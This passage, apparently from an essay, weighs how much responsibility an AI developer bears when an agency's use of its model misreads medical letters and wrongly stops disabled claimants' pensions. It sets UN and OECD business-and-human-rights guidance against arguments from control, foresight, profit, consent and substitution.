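| Involvement | Example from the pension case | What the developer should do | Remedy for the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Its own servers leak claimants' medical letters | Stop the harm and prevent more | Expected |
| Contributes to it | Its engineers design a screen that hides the doctor's letter | Stop its own part and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Expected, to the extent of its contribution |
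| Is directly linked to it | It sells access, and others use the model badly | Use its leverage, and try to gain more if it has too little | Not expected |

The last column matters most to the 300 pensioners. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017) explains that a company with only a direct link need not compensate anyone, though it may choose to help. The developer could offer a remedy other than money, such as running the old letters through a corrected model to find the people affected, but only the agency could restore their pensions.

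The principles count state bodies in a company's value chain among its business relationships, so a developer is still linked to an agency that buys its model through an integrator. The OECD's similar guidelines for multinational companies now extend due diligence to organisations that "receive, license, buy or use" a product, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*. That wording seems broad enough to include an agency that downloads an open-weight model.

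A company with too little leverage could offer the customer training or work with other companies. If that fails, it should assess whom its departure would hurt and consider leaving. John Ruggie, who led the drafting of the principles, wrote in a letter about supply chains that ending the relationship "must be an option", particularly when severe abuse continues without progress (Ruggie, 2016). A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

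The boundary between contributing to harm and being linked to it is hard to draw. In its voluntary guidance on AI, the OECD (2026) counts a company as contributing if it substantially helps or encourages someone else to do harm. It gives the example of a firm that sells software for monitoring workers to an employer with a record of breaking up unions. The employer uses the software to find and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed, because the product lacked safeguards, its intended use was likely to cause harm, and the customer's record was a warning. If a university obtains the same software for research and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no good reason to expect this.

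By that test, a developer that sold access and knew nothing is probably only linked to the lost pensions. If its engineers helped build the tool, leaving out a basic check on local letters would probably count as contributing. They would have known that the tool would influence who kept a pension, and the OECD lists decisions about access to essential public services among its examples of high-risk uses. It is less clear whether a developer contributed if it knew about the fault but did not help build the tool. Under the principles, a company's conduct includes its omissions, and the OECD warns that a link can become a contribution if a company carries on and does nothing. Staying silent for six months while about 150 people lost their pensions looks like enough to count as contributing.

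The UN human rights office has applied the principles to technology companies through its B-Tech Project, which began in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business* (2024). An early paper, OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), covered how customers use a product. Three papers on generative AI followed in November 2023, including a taxonomy of the human rights harms it may cause. The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) assigns responsibilities to suppliers, developers and users. But it describes due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models, which other companies adapt for many purposes, as "an important basis for risk management" along the whole chain. In the pension case, the developer's due diligence provides little basis for managing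 risk if the developer has never tested its model on medical letters from poor countries.

### Control, foresight, profit and the buyer's weakness

The UN principles describe what companies should do without relying on any one moral theory. Several arguments could justify them, and these arguments do not always lead to the same conclusion about the pension case.

A harm like this results from choices by several parties. According to the argument from control, each party could have chosen differently, so each should answer for the choices it controlled. *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert's essay on dri.es defending open-weight models, assigns responsibility for training, testing and release to the developer, for permissions and deployment to the company that builds the product, and for deliberate misuse to the user. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for building websites,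 and does not think the project is to blame when someone runs a fraudulent site on it. But if someone reports a security flaw, Drupal's team prepares a fix and then tells every site owner to upgrade.

On this view the developer is responsible for keeping quiet about a fault it knew of, much as Drupal would be if it ignored a reported flaw, but not for the official who spends less than a minute on a letter. But a company could try to reduce its responsibility by giving up control, for instance by publishing the weights. Buytaert partly avoids this problem by treating the decision to publish as something the developer controls and must answer for.

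Another argument holds that anyone who can foresee a harm and prevent it cheaply should do so, whoever else is also at fault. The American judge Learned Hand gave a version of this test in 1947: a party is careless if a precaution would cost less than the expected harm, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose it would cost the developer $5,000 to have local doctors check the model's reading of 200 old letters, and there is a one in ten chance of a fault that costs pensioners $180,000 a year (300 × $600):

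Cost of the check: $5,000

Expected loss in one year: 0.1 × $180,000 = $18,000

Checking the agency's letters is worth doing. Once another customer has reported the fault, the case for warning customers is very strong, because the harm is nearly certain and an email to them might cost $500 in staff time. Measuring the loss in money also understates it for someone who cannot work and has no other income. But the test depends on what the developer could reasonably foresee, and a developer that had never heard of the agency could hardly have budgeted for checking its letters.

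The test could tempt a developer to avoid learning about harm, since knowledge increases its responsibility. The UN principles reduce this temptation by requiring companies to look for harm, so a developer that never investigated has already failed to meet them.

The argument from profit is that whoever gains from a risky activity should bear some of the losses it causes others. The United Nations principles say that people may see a company as complicit if it appears to benefit from another party's abuse. In the pension case, if the model costs ten cents per review, the developer earns $1,000 a year. Sharing all of that among the pensioners would give each of them $3.33. The agency keeps $180,000 that it should have paid out, so the argument applies mainly to the agency. The developer's real gain may be larger than its fees, for example if the contract helps it enter a new market, but profit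 alone gives the pensioners only a weak claim against the developer.

A better ground for holding a developer responsible is that the customer may be unable to assess the model. It is fair to leave inspection to buyers if they can do it, but a fault that only the seller can discover will be missed if the buyer is expected to find it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) found that governments know less about AI than the companies selling it, and that purchasing staff have little time to question sellers' claims.

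Buytaert mentions American laws that can make a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The essay uses them to show that different rules can cover the seller and the user, but they also fit the pension case well. The bar can see the customer's condition, and the law protects people who, like the pensioners, had no part in the sale. The comparison is weaker when an integrator stands between the developer and the agency, because the developer may never see the agency's condition.

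The table applies each argument to the pension case.

| Argument | Developer sold access and knew nothing | Developer knew of the misreading | Developer's engineers helped build the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Answers for how it tested and described the model | Also answers for warning nobody | Also answers for the instructions and the screen |
| Foresight and cheap prevention | At fault only if a reasonable test would have found the problem | Clearly at fault | Should have tried the tool on local letters |
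| Profit | Owes a small share | Owes the same small share | Owes more if it charged for the work |
| The buyer's weakness | Owes little extra if it could not tell who the buyer was | Should have assumed that some customers could not find the fault | Could easily have asked who would test the tool |

A developer that knew about the fault and helped build the tool has almost no defence against any of the arguments for holding it responsible, except the argument based on profit.

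### The case for leaving it to the institution

Opponents of holding the developer responsible first point out that the agency chose to review pensions this way, that its officials signed off on each decision, and that it could have told them to read the letters. We do not usually blame the maker of a tool for what a competent adult decides to do with it. Blaming the developer could even make matters worse, since an official who can say "the model's maker should have caught that" has less reason to read the file.

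Wang (2026), who has designed a system for organisations to approve and record what their AI does, argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the organisation that authorises an important action and bears the consequences should have the final say over it. Giving the developer the final say, Wang argues, would risk "authority without consequence". Wang accepts that developers should limit dangerous capabilities, but not that they should decide what a customer may do in its ordinary work.

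The objection is stronger when the customer is a government. Suppose the developer refuses to supply the agency until an independent panel hears appeals. How a country reviews its pension decisions is a question for its legislature, even if the panel may be an excellent idea, and no voter there can remove the developer's board. Technology companies already perform functions that once belonged to states, "largely without democratic mandate", as Engin and colleagues put it. Anyone worried about the power of a few American companies has reason to be uneasy about asking them to supervise foreign ministries. Under the United Nations principles, companies should also not undermine a state's ability to meet its own human rights obligations.

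Poor countries could also lose useful tools. The $5,000 check was worth its cost to the pensioners, but the developer earns only $1,000 a year from the agency. If the developer had to pay for the check, the cost would take up five years of fees, so it might well turn the agency away. Disabled people waiting for a first decision could then wait longer, and nobody would record the delay as a harm done by the developer. Engin and colleagues argue that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would clearly help. The same could be said of a company that makes the system unavailable.

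The remaining objection is that developers cannot foresee how every customer will use their models. The software industry group BSA points out that one model can run search engines, chatbots and spam filters, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, finds that this range of uses makes responsibility harder to allocate. No developer could list every way thousands of customers might misread every word in every language. A duty to foresee everything would either be impossible to meet or stop companies from selling general-purpose models.

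This last objection defeats a duty to predict every error, but the case for developer responsibility doesn't need so strict a duty. A developer may not know what "stable" means in one country's medical letters and still know that public agencies will use its model to decide benefits. Anthropic's usage policy names that use. The OECD advises companies with very many customers to work out where serious harm is most likely and examine those areas first, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Following this advice would not guarantee that a developer found this fault, but it would give the developer a reason to test its model on medical letters before recipe suggestions.

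The two sides also agree more than they appear to. Hardly anyone wants a developer to decide an individual's pension, and Wang would let a developer restrict what its model can do. They disagree mostly about whether a developer should set minimum conditions for institutions that cannot or will not set their own.

### Does a customer's weakness raise or lower the duty?

According to the buyer-weakness argument, the developer has reason to do more because the agency lacks testers. Opponents can reply that treating a government as incompetent is insulting, and that extra requirements fall hardest on the countries that most need help.

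Separating the duty to help from a duty to refuse resolves some of this disagreement. A plain-language warning about "stable" leaves every decision with the agency. Weak capacity is a good reason to expect more help of this kind, because a stronger agency could have found the fault itself. It is much less of a reason to refuse a sale. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights is concerned that poorer countries may suffer AI's harms and also miss its benefits, and both concerns apply here.

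Weak accountability raises a different problem, one that information alone cannot fix. If the agency's director knew about the misreading and kept the tool because it saved money, a warning would achieve nothing. Wang's principle gives authority to whoever bears the consequences, which is sensible for a bank that will lose its own money or face its own regulator. In the pension agency's case, it does not support Wang's conclusion, because the pensioners bear nearly all the consequences and have no authority, while the agency gains $180,000 from its mistakes and its director chooses the people who hear complaints.

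Weak oversight of an agency weakens the claim that the developer should defer to it because it will answer for its errors. It does not transfer the agency's authority to the developer, which bears even fewer of the consequences. The developer's own government may not step in either, since international law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad. If every outside check is missing, the developer's refusal to go along with a known abuse may be the only check left, though it is a poor substitute for a court.

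### Can an unaccountable government consent for its people?

The agency accepted a contract that made it responsible for checking the model's output. Between two businesses, that might settle who is responsible, because a firm that agrees to take a risk and loses its own money has little to complain about.

The pensioners themselves never agreed to the risk. A government can sometimes accept risks on its citizens' behalf, as it does when it approves a vaccine or builds a road, and one reason people accept this is that they can vote the government out or challenge it in court. Where they can do neither, the government's agreement is weaker evidence that they would accept the risk. The agency may not have chosen very freely either. The Working Group points out that only a few large companies develop AI, so public buyers often have little choice and can become locked in to one supplier.

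An unelected government's consent still counts for something, because the people living under it need pensions and clinics, and somebody has to sign the contracts. A developer that disregarded all such consent would further harm people who already have a bad government. An elected government's consent also has limits. Disabled pensioners are a small minority almost everywhere, and a majority cannot consent on their behalf to a tool that misreads their letters.

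A more convincing position is that the agency's consent settles only what the agency and the developer owe each other, such as who pays for servers or who bears the loss if the project fails. It does not release either of them from what they owe the pensioners. Consent from the pensioners themselves would carry more weight, provided they could refuse without losing the pension.

Local law can also conflict with the company's responsibility. If a ministry ordered the company to keep the tool's faults secret, then under the United Nations principles it should look for ways to respect human rights as far as it could. For example, it might not be able to name the agency, but it could warn all its customers that the model misreads "stable".

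### Does it matter that someone else would sell it?

A developer told about the 300 pensioners might reply that a rival would take over the contract within a month. Rivals and open-weight models make this plausible for routine office work. Refusing to sell would save nobody's pension if the rival's model made the same mistake. If it made more mistakes, refusing would end the developer's involvement but leave pensioners worse off. Anyone who judges actions by their results has to take this argument seriously.

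It depends on a prediction, though, and the party making the prediction benefits from it. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival with the same fault takes the contract, and a 30 per cent chance that officials go back to reading letters by hand and wrongly stop 100 pensions a year. Refusing would then prevent an average of 60 wrongful decisions a year:

0.3 × (300 − 100) = 60

That is far fewer than 300, but it is not zero. The argument also cannot be a complete excuse, because it clears every company whenever enough of them are willing to take part. If three developers could serve the agency, and each sells because it correctly predicts that the other two would, all three are excused, even though they could have protected the pensioners by refusing together.

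Buytaert argues that before blocking the release of a model, a government should have clear evidence that the restriction would reduce the danger and not "merely shift access" to another country or channel. That is a sensible test for a law, whose purpose is to change what happens, but a company may still be responsible for its own part even when a ban would fail the test. A council might reasonably decide not to ban a product that people can buy in the next town, but a shop that knowingly sold a faulty one would still owe its customers an apology and a refund.

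The substitution argument also bears only on whether to sell. It gives a developer no reason to keep quiet about the misreading, leave the doctor's letter off the screen, or skip a test it could afford. If anything, a developer that says it stays because its rivals would do worse has taken on an obligation to do better than them. Under the UN principles, a company should consider whom its departure would hurt, which leaves room for this reasoning, but the existence of a rival does not excuse harm the company has contributed to.

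The argument is strongest when the harm is accidental and the developer can reduce it by staying. It is much weaker if the director wants the tool in order to stop the pensions of the government's critics. The developer would then be helping with a deliberate wrong, and most people think it matters who does that, even if someone else would do it instead. The law on complicity tends to take the same view. The United Nations commentary describes the standard in international criminal law as knowingly giving practical help that has a "substantial effect" on a crime. It includes no exception for help that a competitor would have given.
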